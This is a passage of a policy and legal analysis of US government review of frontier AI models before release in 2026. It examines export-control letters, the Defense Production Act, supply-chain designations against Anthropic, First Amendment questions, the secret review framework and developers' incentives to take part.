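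Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. A letter binds only the company that receives it, takes effect at once and need not appear in the Federal Register. The department had earlier used them to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. They make sense when officials learn that a dangerous shipment will leave within days. But when officials use them to make policy, other companies cannot find out what the policy is. It is also unclear whether the agencies had formally identified models like Fable 5 as an emerging technology before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. If they had not, Anthropic could have argued that he had skipped a step Congress required.

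The "deemed export" rule, which extended the June ban to foreigners inside the United States, is open to a different objection. It normally applies when a foreigner inspects or receives the technology itself, for example by reading a design file. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. This is a good reason to doubt that the rule covers ordinary customers, although it may well cover Anthropic's foreign engineers. The government could reply that some answers themselves contain controlled technology, such as a method for breaking into a computer, but that would justify controlling those answers, not the whole model.

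Remote use has caused problems for export controls before. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers who could not buy restricted chips rented access to them in overseas data centres, and that the department did not issue an interim rule against this until 16 November 2026.

The act also gives the department no power over what Americans use within the United States. A developer that could check its customers' citizenship, which Anthropic could not do in June, could keep serving Americans. It would still have to keep its own foreign staff away from the model, and few AI companies could work that way for long.

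A company that receives such a letter has few ways to challenge it. In most fields it could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law that lets courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority, but Congress exempted export controls from that act. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) confirmed that a company on an export blacklist could not sue under it. The company could still argue that the department had plainly exceeded its powers, but the court described that as a very hard case to win. A company can also bring constitutional claims. Within the department, it can appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, who defended the June letter before Congress.

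Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days, before any court had ruled on them, so it is still unclear whether the act covers a model that customers use over the internet. This uncertainty helps the government, because a developer would have to keep its product off the market while it litigated the question.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that presidents could direct industry towards military needs. The president may require companies to put government orders first, and may allocate materials, services and facilities, where he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". This test is easy to meet because the act defines national defence broadly and leaves the judgment to the president. But he may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds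 that it is scarce and essential, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market.

These powers help a government get more of something. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February 2026 that he might invoke the act to make the company supply Claude without its usual restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It would be much harder to use the act to keep a model off the market, because software is not scarce in the ordinary sense. A developer can serve another customer by renting more computers.

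The act may be more useful for getting access to a model. It lets the president demand reports and inspect a company's records and property where this helps to administer the act. President Biden relied on it in 2023 to require reports from developers of very large models. A president could argue that "property" includes an unreleased model, which would let officials test it. Officials must first define the purpose of an inspection and establish that no agency already has adequate data. A court might also doubt that Congress had AI evaluations in mind.

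The act exempts its regulations from the usual rule-making procedure but not from judicial review, so a developer could challenge an agency's order in court. But the act's broad wording would make this harder, because it gives judges few standards for reviewing the president's decision. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

### Procurement and supply-chain designations

The government can also threaten to stop buying from a developer that declines a review, since it may choose which AI products to buy, like any customer. That would matter little to a developer with few government contracts. Designating the developer a supply-chain risk does more damage, because it also affects contractors that use the developer's models in their government work.

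Two statutes allow such designations. Hegseth used both against Anthropic in early March, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 covers military procurement for national security systems and defines the risk as an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

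Under both statutes, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone these steps in an urgent case. The company then has 60 days from the notice to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

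Neither statute gives anyone power over a model's release, and a designated developer may still sell its model to the whole private sector. But Anthropic estimated that the measures of February and March, which went well beyond the two designations, would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Most developers would accept a 30-day review to avoid such a loss.

### The two rulings on Anthropic

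On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk, and the department conceded that it had made procedural errors. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation but produced no evidence that the company could do either once the department had installed the model.

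Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence came largely from officials' own statements, such as Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance". His threat to use the Defense Production Act also counted against the government, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security and not a danger to it. Lin found that officials had also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by punishing the company without notice or a chance to respond.

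On due process, Lin drew on *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of laser sensors, on a list of Chinese military companies. The court held that unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must tell a company about such a label beforehand, disclose the unclassified material behind it and let the company reply in writing.

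On 25 September, a different panel of judges, at the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on section 4713 and upheld that designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send out updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority also rejected the claims of retaliation and unfair procedure.

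The two statutes are worded differently, which explains part of the disagreement. The majority read "otherwise manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", so the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Anthropic's petition for rehearing, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The judges also weighed the harm differently. When the panel refused in April to suspend the designation, it contrasted a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company with judicial management of military AI during an active conflict. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the panel acknowledged at the time that the case raised "novel and difficult questions".

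Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer suggested a less intrusive measure, that the Pentagon simply not buy the model. That seems a strong argument when the worry is about the Pentagon's own copy. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the supply-risk designation, arguing that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. But he agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review.

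Under the majority's reading in the September ruling, almost any AI developer that sells to the government could qualify as a supply-chain risk, because all of them train their models and can update them. If a developer declined a voluntary review, an official could argue that the government had no other way to know what was in the model. Before excluding the developer, officials would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would work, but the ruling suggests that the court would not examine those findings very strictly.

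Under Lin's ruling, a developer has a strong constitutional claim if officials announce that they are punishing it for criticising them, but a much weaker one if they act quietly and write a plausible memorandum. Fable 5's withdrawal in June would have been harder to challenge as retaliation than the March designations, because Amazon's report gave officials a reason unrelated to Anthropic's opinions. Anthropic would have had a better argument about due process, since officials gave it 90 minutes and did not describe the threat. The government would have answered that a weakness in a model already on sale was urgent, and that courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

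Neither ruling settles the law on pre-release review, because neither case was about whether a company may release a model. The D.C. Circuit applied a procurement statute. Lin's ruling reaches further, because she found that officials used the government's sovereign power, not just its freedom as a customer, when they barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since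 2018.

### Prior restraint and model weights

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech or publication before it happens, rather than penalizing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film licensing board, the Supreme Court set conditions for any system of this kind. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. If it wants to ban the film, it must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly.

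Whether this applies to AI depends on whether releasing a model is speech. The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and the export rules of the 1990s required a licence for that. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for him two to one in 1999. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they referred a case to the president, and applicants could not go to court.

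*Bernstein* is weaker support than its fame suggests, because the appeals court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed the rules before those judges could rule. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, but one of them, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), allowed fairly strict regulation of what code does when a computer runs it.

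Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code, since they are billions of numbers that no human wrote or can read. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which examines the litigation risks of licensing, likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

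An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech" themselves. A restriction would then have to survive strict scrutiny, under which the government must prove that the measure serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Rozenshtein's view seems more persuasive for the weights. A researcher may be making a point by publishing weights, but people also make points through many acts that governments can regulate.

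For closed models, the First Amendment argument is about the output, since the developer never publishes the weights. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, offers two grounds for protecting it: Americans' right to receive ideas from any source, and the editorial control developers exercise when they choose training data and set guardrails, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's answers are not communications from one human to another, because its maker may disagree with them or never have thought of them. It accepts that the First Amendment still sets some limits.

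If the output does have some protection, a ban on a model because of its political opinions would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A delay because the model can break into computer networks is much easier to defend, since the government's reason is unrelated to the ideas the model expresses. But such a delay also holds back everything harmless that the model could write. A court would want to know how long the delay lasted and whether the developer could have released the model with the hacking abilities blocked.

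The administration's exemption for open-weight models avoids the strongest version of the free-speech claim, because people who publish weights for others to study look most like Bernstein. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. This is sensible advice for Congress, since deadlines and quick access to a judge would burden the government little and could save the whole system if a court later decided that weights are speech.

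### Informal pressure

A voluntary review is not a prior restraint if the developer freely agrees to it. But the government can't avoid the First Amendment by replacing orders with threats. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It had no power to ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what they had done about the listed titles. The distributors stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was censorship, even without a formal order.

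The court restated the rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had allegedly told insurers that she would be lenient about other violations if they stopped doing business with the gun-rights group. Courts ask whether officials' conduct, seen in context, conveys a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. They consider the officials' tone, their power over the listener, how the listener understood them, and whether the officials mentioned consequences.

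The GPT-5.6 request of June 2026 meets much of this test. The White House asked politely, but soon after Fable 5's shutdown, and Kessler later spoke openly of the tools that BIS could use. The test also requires an aim to suppress speech, which is missing here. Officials said they were worried about hacking, and there is no sign that they objected to any message the model's output might contain. A developer could therefore complain of coercion but would need another legal basis, such as a claim that officials were exercising a power Congress never gave them.

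Finding a plaintiff is also hard. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and a company that has regained officials' goodwill has little reason to sue them. Customers who had to wait for the model could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court held that social media users who blamed officials for platforms' decisions to remove posts lacked standing, because they had not shown that the platforms acted because of the officials rather than for their own reasons. OpenAI had planned two more weeks of testing anyway, so its customers would also have difficulty showing that officials caused the delay.

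### The major questions doctrine

When an agency claims power over a matter of vast economic and political significance, courts may require clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court named this rule the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old provision to move the country's power generation away from coal.

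A court would have good reason to apply the doctrine to a general system of approval for frontier models. AI companies are among the most valuable in the world, Congress has debated licensing since 2023 without enacting it, and the Export Control Reform Act covers exports, not domestic releases. The case for applying it to a letter about two models is weaker, because the government can present the letter as one ordinary decision about foreign access. If BIS sent such a letter whenever a developer skipped the review, the letters would look much more like a licensing system that Congress never passed.

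It is uncertain how far the doctrine applies to national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the court had not applied it in that area. In February 2026, the court ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise Trump's tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

If Congress passed a licensing statute, it would end the objection that the government lacks statutory authority, but it would strengthen the First Amendment objection, because a legal ban on release without approval is easier to challenge as a prior restraint than a request is. De facto licensing has a thin statutory basis, but developers have trouble getting a court to review it.

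### The unpublished framework

Anyone who wants to challenge a decision first has to know the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the public has never seen it. The White House argued that parts of the evaluation have to stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information (TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*). An official told reporters in August that the administration would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified.

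On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the partners and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues mainly that secrecy prevents oversight, because Congress can't supervise a programme whose terms it hasn't seen and courts can't review a decision they can't identify. It adds that companies left out of the programme don't know why.

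The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would withhold every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the accompanying index:

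| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 pages | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies about cleared partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

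The index describes the 28 messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". This supports the press reports that officials were approving partner lists, which a White House official had played down in July. The dates show that officials began clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework and were still doing so two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The review was therefore operating in September, although the index does not name the model involved.

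The government listed only the draft order in response to the question about legal authority. Lawyers may have analysed that question in documents that the search missed or that other offices hold. But if no other record exists, officials have no separate legal basis for the framework, and it rests on developers' consent.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so the claim that it applies to the whole framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Even if some passages are classified, the agency would normally have to release the rest, though the government maintains that it can't separate any part. Its use of the exemption for internal deliberations is also doubtful, because courts don't let agencies use that exemption to hide rules they apply. The privilege for presidential communications is broader. The government has a stronger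 claim for withholding the partners' names, which it says it derived from developers' confidential customer lists, because the act protects such information. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

Pressure from outside the courts has not worked so far either. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote in June about reports that CAISI had orders to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). In August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for publication in September, according to Semafor. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which led that effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that governing AI without accountability would probably reduce public trust. Conner (2026), in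 *The Many Open Questions*, added that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so from January their committee chairs can issue subpoenas rather than only write letters. Lau and colleagues report that incoming chairs have promised oversight of AI companies and of the White House's ties to industry. Classification does not fully protect records from a subpoena, because members can read secret documents behind closed doors. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and such disputes often take months. The White House has also named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office withheld the records (Boston 25 News' *Justice Department moves to have lawsuit dismissed*).

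### A procedural test

Developers can plan around a review and contest it if they know what triggers it, how long it lasts, what happens if officials don't answer in time, why officials decided as they did, and who can overrule them. The table applies these questions to the review and to the two backstop powers that the government has used.

| | Review under the order | Export-control letter | Designation under section 4713 |
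|---|---|---|---|
| Published trigger | No; the threshold is secret | Only a general test in the statute | Yes, but very broad |
| Time limit | 30 days before partner access; none for the partner stage | None for the letter; normally 90 days for a licence application | 30 days for the company to respond, except in urgent cases |
| Default if officials are silent | None stated; the developer is free to proceed on paper | The ban continues | The company stays eligible until officials designate it |
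| Written reasons | Not required by the order | Not in full; required if officials deny a licence | Required |
| Appeal | None | To the head of BIS; very limited in court | To the D.C. Circuit |

The review gives developers the weakest protections, partly because it is called voluntary. If officials only give advice, there is no decision to explain or appeal. But once developers in practice wait for officials' agreement, they need these protections as much as licence applicants do, and the order gives them only a partial time limit.

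It matters what happens by default when officials miss the deadline. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 September and has heard nothing by 1 October. Under the order it may give the model to its partners, but after June it can't be sure that silence means consent. The framework could provide that officials who miss the deadline are treated as having no objection, and may reopen the matter only on new evidence. This would also put pressure on the agencies to finish, whereas if silence meant "no", an understaffed agency could block a model by failing to complete its review.

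A slow appeal is of little use. The D.C. Circuit expedited Anthropic's case and still took 200 days from petition to judgment, which is longer than a frontier model stays at the frontier. A useful appeal would have to go to somebody outside the reviewing agencies, such as a small panel of judges or experts with security clearances, who could rule within a week or two. Developers could still go to court afterwards.

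Officials reasonably reply that the science is too young for fixed rules. A threshold published in August might be useless by December. Formal rule-making takes a year or more, so the agencies would end up defending a test for models that nobody uses any longer. Fixed criteria could also force them to clear a model that experts found alarming for a reason no one had foreseen.

This is a good argument against writing a detailed threshold into a statute or regulation. It is a much weaker argument against the other protections, because a deadline, a default, a written explanation and an appeal don't depend on how good the tests are. If anything, they matter more when the tests are poor, since officials will make more mistakes. The agencies could also publish a provisional trigger with an expiry date and replace it every few months, while keeping the power to call in an unusual model for review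 if they explain why.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the reasons behind a decision. If CAISI found a way around a model's safeguards, a public explanation could teach attackers the method. But the developer needs that information to repair the model, and its cleared staff could get the full reasons immediately. The public could get a short notice with the outcome and the type of risk, then the details after the repair. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way. Similarly, when the government labels a company a military risk, the *Hesai* decision normally requires officials to disclose the unclassified part of their case before they act.

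## Why developers take part

Executive Order 14409 doesn't oblige developers to submit their models, and submitting one takes time and money. Some may do it because the testing helps them, others because they fear what officials will do if they refuse. Their reasons affect how long the scheme can last. Developers that value the testing will probably keep submitting models under any administration, but those acting only out of fear will stop once they no longer believe the threat.

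### Benefits and costs

Government testers may find a weakness in a model's safeguards before customers do, when it is cheaper and less embarrassing to fix. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to collaborate more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies. The law firm Steptoe told its clients that participants might also face less scrutiny from regulators and sell to the government faster, because agencies would already have vetted the technology, though this is a guess about how agencies will behave. Participants can also tell customers that the government has examined their models, although they can't point to published findings and the White House denies approving anything. Finally, a source told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

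The main drawback of taking part is delay, because a frontier model is most valuable while it is ahead of its rivals. Developers also expose secrets, first to the agencies and then to the trusted partners. Steptoe noted that it was unclear how the administration would protect intellectual property once partners had the model. Engineers also have to answer probing questions about the model's design and training data instead of working on the next model.

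Two further drawbacks are less certain. According to one report, "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, which Nolan took to mean the developer's own staff. It may well refer only to government employees, but if Nolan is right, a developer would lose some use of its best model for up to a month. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may output.

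### The choice as an inequality

A developer that cares only about money should take part if:

daily cost of delay × days of delay < (added chance of a shutdown from refusing × loss from a shutdown) + other benefits

Suppose a large developer loses $5 million for each day a new model is late, so a 30-day delay for review costs $150 million. Suppose also that a shutdown costs $40 million a day, so one lasting 19 days, like Anthropic's in June, costs $760 million. These dollar amounts are invented. The daily cost of a shutdown is higher because it interrupts customers who have built the model into their work, while a delay only postpones sales. If review has no other benefits, the developer should take part when refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than 150/760, or about 20 percentage points. If the testing and goodwill are worth $50 million, that threshold falls to 100/760,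 or about 13 percentage points.

| Case | Net cost of taking part | Loss from a shutdown | Break-even added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer, 30-day delay | $150 million | $760 million | 20% |
| The same, with $50 million of other benefits | $100 million | $760 million | 13% |
| The same as the first, but 20 of the days overlap with its own testing | $50 million | $760 million | 7% |
| The same as the first, under the 90-day draft of May | $450 million | $760 million | 59% |
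| Small developer that survives a shutdown | $20 million | $38 million | 53% |
| Small developer that a shutdown would bankrupt | $20 million | $500 million | 4% |

The length of the review window strongly affects whether developers should take part. Under the 90-day draft, taking part would have made sense for the large developer only if it thought a shutdown was more likely than not. David Sacks therefore had reason to call the cut to 30 days "a game changer". If most of the 30 days overlap with the developer's own testing and the other benefits are worth $50 million, it should take part even if nobody threatens it.

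The daily cost also depends on what rivals do. If all the leading developers wait for the same review, none of them falls far behind the others, and the cost might drop from $5 million a day to $2 million, which would put the break-even at about 8%. If one rival skipped the review, the cost would rise again for the rest.

Taking part doesn't remove the risk of a shutdown, so the relevant figure is how much refusing adds to it. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before the Commerce Department forced the model offline. If a developer thinks the chance of a shutdown is 30% when it refuses and 15% when it takes part, refusing adds only 15 percentage points. That is enough to justify taking part only if there are other benefits too. Officials who punish a company that cooperated therefore weaken the next company's incentive to cooperate.

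The inequality also treats a certain loss of $100 million as equivalent to a 10% chance of losing $1 billion, but few companies do. Clark (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s AI Order Tests Big Tech’s Appetite for Oversight* that OpenAI and Anthropic were candidates to list their shares, and that investors would look closely at regulatory risk. A shutdown in the weeks before a listing could cost far more than the lost sales, so a company preparing to list might take part at much lower odds than the table suggests.

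### Small, open-weight and foreign developers

The small developer in the table loses $500,000 for each day of delay and spends another $5 million on lawyers, secure systems and staff for the review. A shutdown would cost it $2 million a day if it survived, so its break-even is 53%. Without the $5 million of fixed costs, the break-even would still be about 39%, because a day of delay costs this developer a quarter as much as a day of shutdown, compared with an eighth for the large developer. But a start-up with one product may not survive 19 days without it. If the owners would lose a company worth $500 million, the break-even falls to 4%. In practice, the added chance of a shutdown may be close to zero, since officials have concentrated on the leading models. A small developer with an ordinary model can reasonably ignore the scheme, but one that unexpectedly catches up with the leaders has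 more reason than anybody to take part.

The framework's exemption removes most of the threat for developers of open-weight models. Officials also can't recall published weights, so they would have to act before publication. The inequality then depends mainly on whether the other benefits exceed the losses from delay. They might if customers started to prefer government-reviewed models, but it is unclear whether an open-weight developer could get a review.

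Chinese developers have little reason to take part. A European or Canadian developer has a harder choice, because it may want American customers but would have to show its best model to a foreign intelligence agency. Suppose it is as large as the first developer in the table and makes a quarter of its sales in the United States. A shutdown there would cost it $190 million. If it held the model back everywhere during the review, its break-even would be 79%. If it held the model back only in the United States, the delay would also cost a quarter as much, and the break-even would return to 20%. It would therefore be tempted to release at home first, and American defenders would lose the head start that the review is meant to give them.

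### Regulation by threat

Officials can influence developers through the threat of a shutdown without passing a rule or winning a case. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *Agency Threats* (2011) that threats can be better than binding rules when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear. Threats are much harder to justify in a settled industry.

Wu used "threats" to mean warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which an agency signals that it may act against some behaviour. An agency that writes rules too early may lock in bad ones for years, and then spend more years defending them in court. If it does nothing, the industry's habits form without anybody representing the public. An agency can make a threat quickly and withdraw it if it proves mistaken.

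Wu's examples include a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to let customers use the applications they wanted. The FCC soon investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled within a month and paid $15,000, although the FCC had never turned Powell's principles into a rule. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) uses the same case to argue against Wu. By the time courts found that the FCC lacked the power to make such rules, the rest of the industry had understood the message.

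Brito compared the method to a protection racket, in which one burnt shop is enough to persuade the other shopkeepers. He also made several more specific objections:

- Agencies have other choices besides making a rule and doing nothing. They can investigate, hold workshops or issue emergency rules.
- Threats have costs even when nobody carries them out. They change behaviour only because companies expect to suffer if they ignore them, and an official's mistake does more damage in a fast-moving industry.
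- Officials may be reluctant to withdraw a threat, because they want to protect their reputation.
- Companies can't plan when they don't know how officials will use their power.

Frontier AI is close to the kind of industry Wu had in mind. No agency could have written a sensible rule in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Brito's first objection is only partly convincing here. The Commerce Department had been testing models since 2024, so it could learn the facts, but only with the developers' consent. An investigation also would not have delayed a dangerous release.

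His objection about planning is stronger. Even on Wu's account, companies should be able to tell from a threat what behaviour the agency wants. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained in late June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to release a model like Mythos. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) found that case-by-case intervention was creating major uncertainty. By the end of that month, some people in the industry wished for Biden-style regulation, according to a Politico report relayed by PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Wu's argument can excuse the improvisation of the spring and early summer, but not keeping the whole framework secret after the agencies had finished it, because by then they had decided what they wanted.

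*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) proposed instead that agencies get the power to impose a moratorium on a risky new technology while regulators organised experiments to learn about the dangers. A moratorium would be more open than a threat, but much harsher than a 30-day review if it stopped a frontier model for as long as the experiments took.

A weak threat can also last because nobody tests it. In *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, Reid (2026) examined the FCC's threats against broadcasters over the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel. He stressed that even flagrant threats are hard to remedy in court and that it is important for companies to refuse to comply. AI developers have the same problem. If one refused and officials backed down, every developer would benefit, but the one that refused would bear the whole risk, so each would prefer that a rival go first.

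### What developers said and did in 2026

The best evidence that developers really support testing comes from cases where they could have refused with little risk. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government tests in 2024, when nobody was threatening to withdraw their models. In the first week of June 2026, a week before the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI said it would comply with the new order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right". OpenAI was still under some pressure when it made these statements, because the White House had already stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies that spring.

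Anthropic's position in June is harder to explain by fear. It protested the shutdown in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, but in the same statement it supported a statutory power to block unsafe releases. In October it was privately offering lawmakers a draft bill to create such a power. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster, defined as over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or losses above $1 billion. No other part of the government could suspend a model. The bill would also require independent evaluations. Anthropic seems to want testing and some government power to block models, but also protection from another phone call giving it 90 minutes to comply.

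Another case is the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration of November 2026. The US government did not sign it, so American officials had no obvious reason to punish a company that stayed out. Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere all promised to permit some independent testing, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, but Google and Meta had not signed. Yet Google had given the US government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Google may care more about its relations with Washington, though it could have had other reasons not to sign. The Paris promises are also weak evidence of support, since it is unclear how anyone will enforce them.

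Self-interest also explains some of the support. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that OpenAI, in its June policy framework, asked for both a stronger CAISI and a federal law that would override state AI laws. OpenAI may be willing to accept federal testing in exchange for a single set of rules.

The GPT-5.6 preview is the clearest evidence that developers take part under pressure. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect them to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 companies. In a social media post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. He told staff it was "not our preferred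 long term model".

OpenAI acted differently with GPT-6 Astra. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published on the day of the release, Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". He said it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." The "of course" could express conviction or resignation. These remarks establish that officials reviewed Astra, but not how long they took or whether they asked for changes. Altman also said that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved.

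The evidence suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI would let the government test their models even if it didn't threaten them. Both had also chosen partners for limited previews before the order existed. But they objected to government control over who gets a model and when, and OpenAI accepted that control only after seeing what happened to Anthropic. There is too little public evidence to say the same of Google, and even less about Meta or SpaceX.

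### The advantage of knowing the rules

The companies that attended the August briefing know more about the framework than competitors that did not. They can plan a launch around the review, prepare the right documents and tell investors how long the review should take. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that smaller and open-source companies were generally left out of the administration's conversations, though Forlini's sources said that several smaller companies attended the briefing.

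This unequal access has been observed, but its effects on the market are still predictions. The groups that signed the September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that it could lead to regulatory capture, in which leading companies shape the rules for their own benefit, and could entrench the largest developers' models. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, also considered the secrecy an advantage for established companies. Semafor reported a concern within the industry that companies outside the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. If one of them developed a dangerous model, the government would then miss it.

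So far, the largest developers have also borne most of the burden. Officials took Anthropic's models off the market and delayed OpenAI's, while smaller companies could release theirs as usual. The advantage of being briefed will matter more if customers start to treat a government review as a mark of quality, or if a smaller company gets close to the frontier. There is no public evidence yet that customers have switched developers because of a government review.

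### Release dates, open weights and internal use

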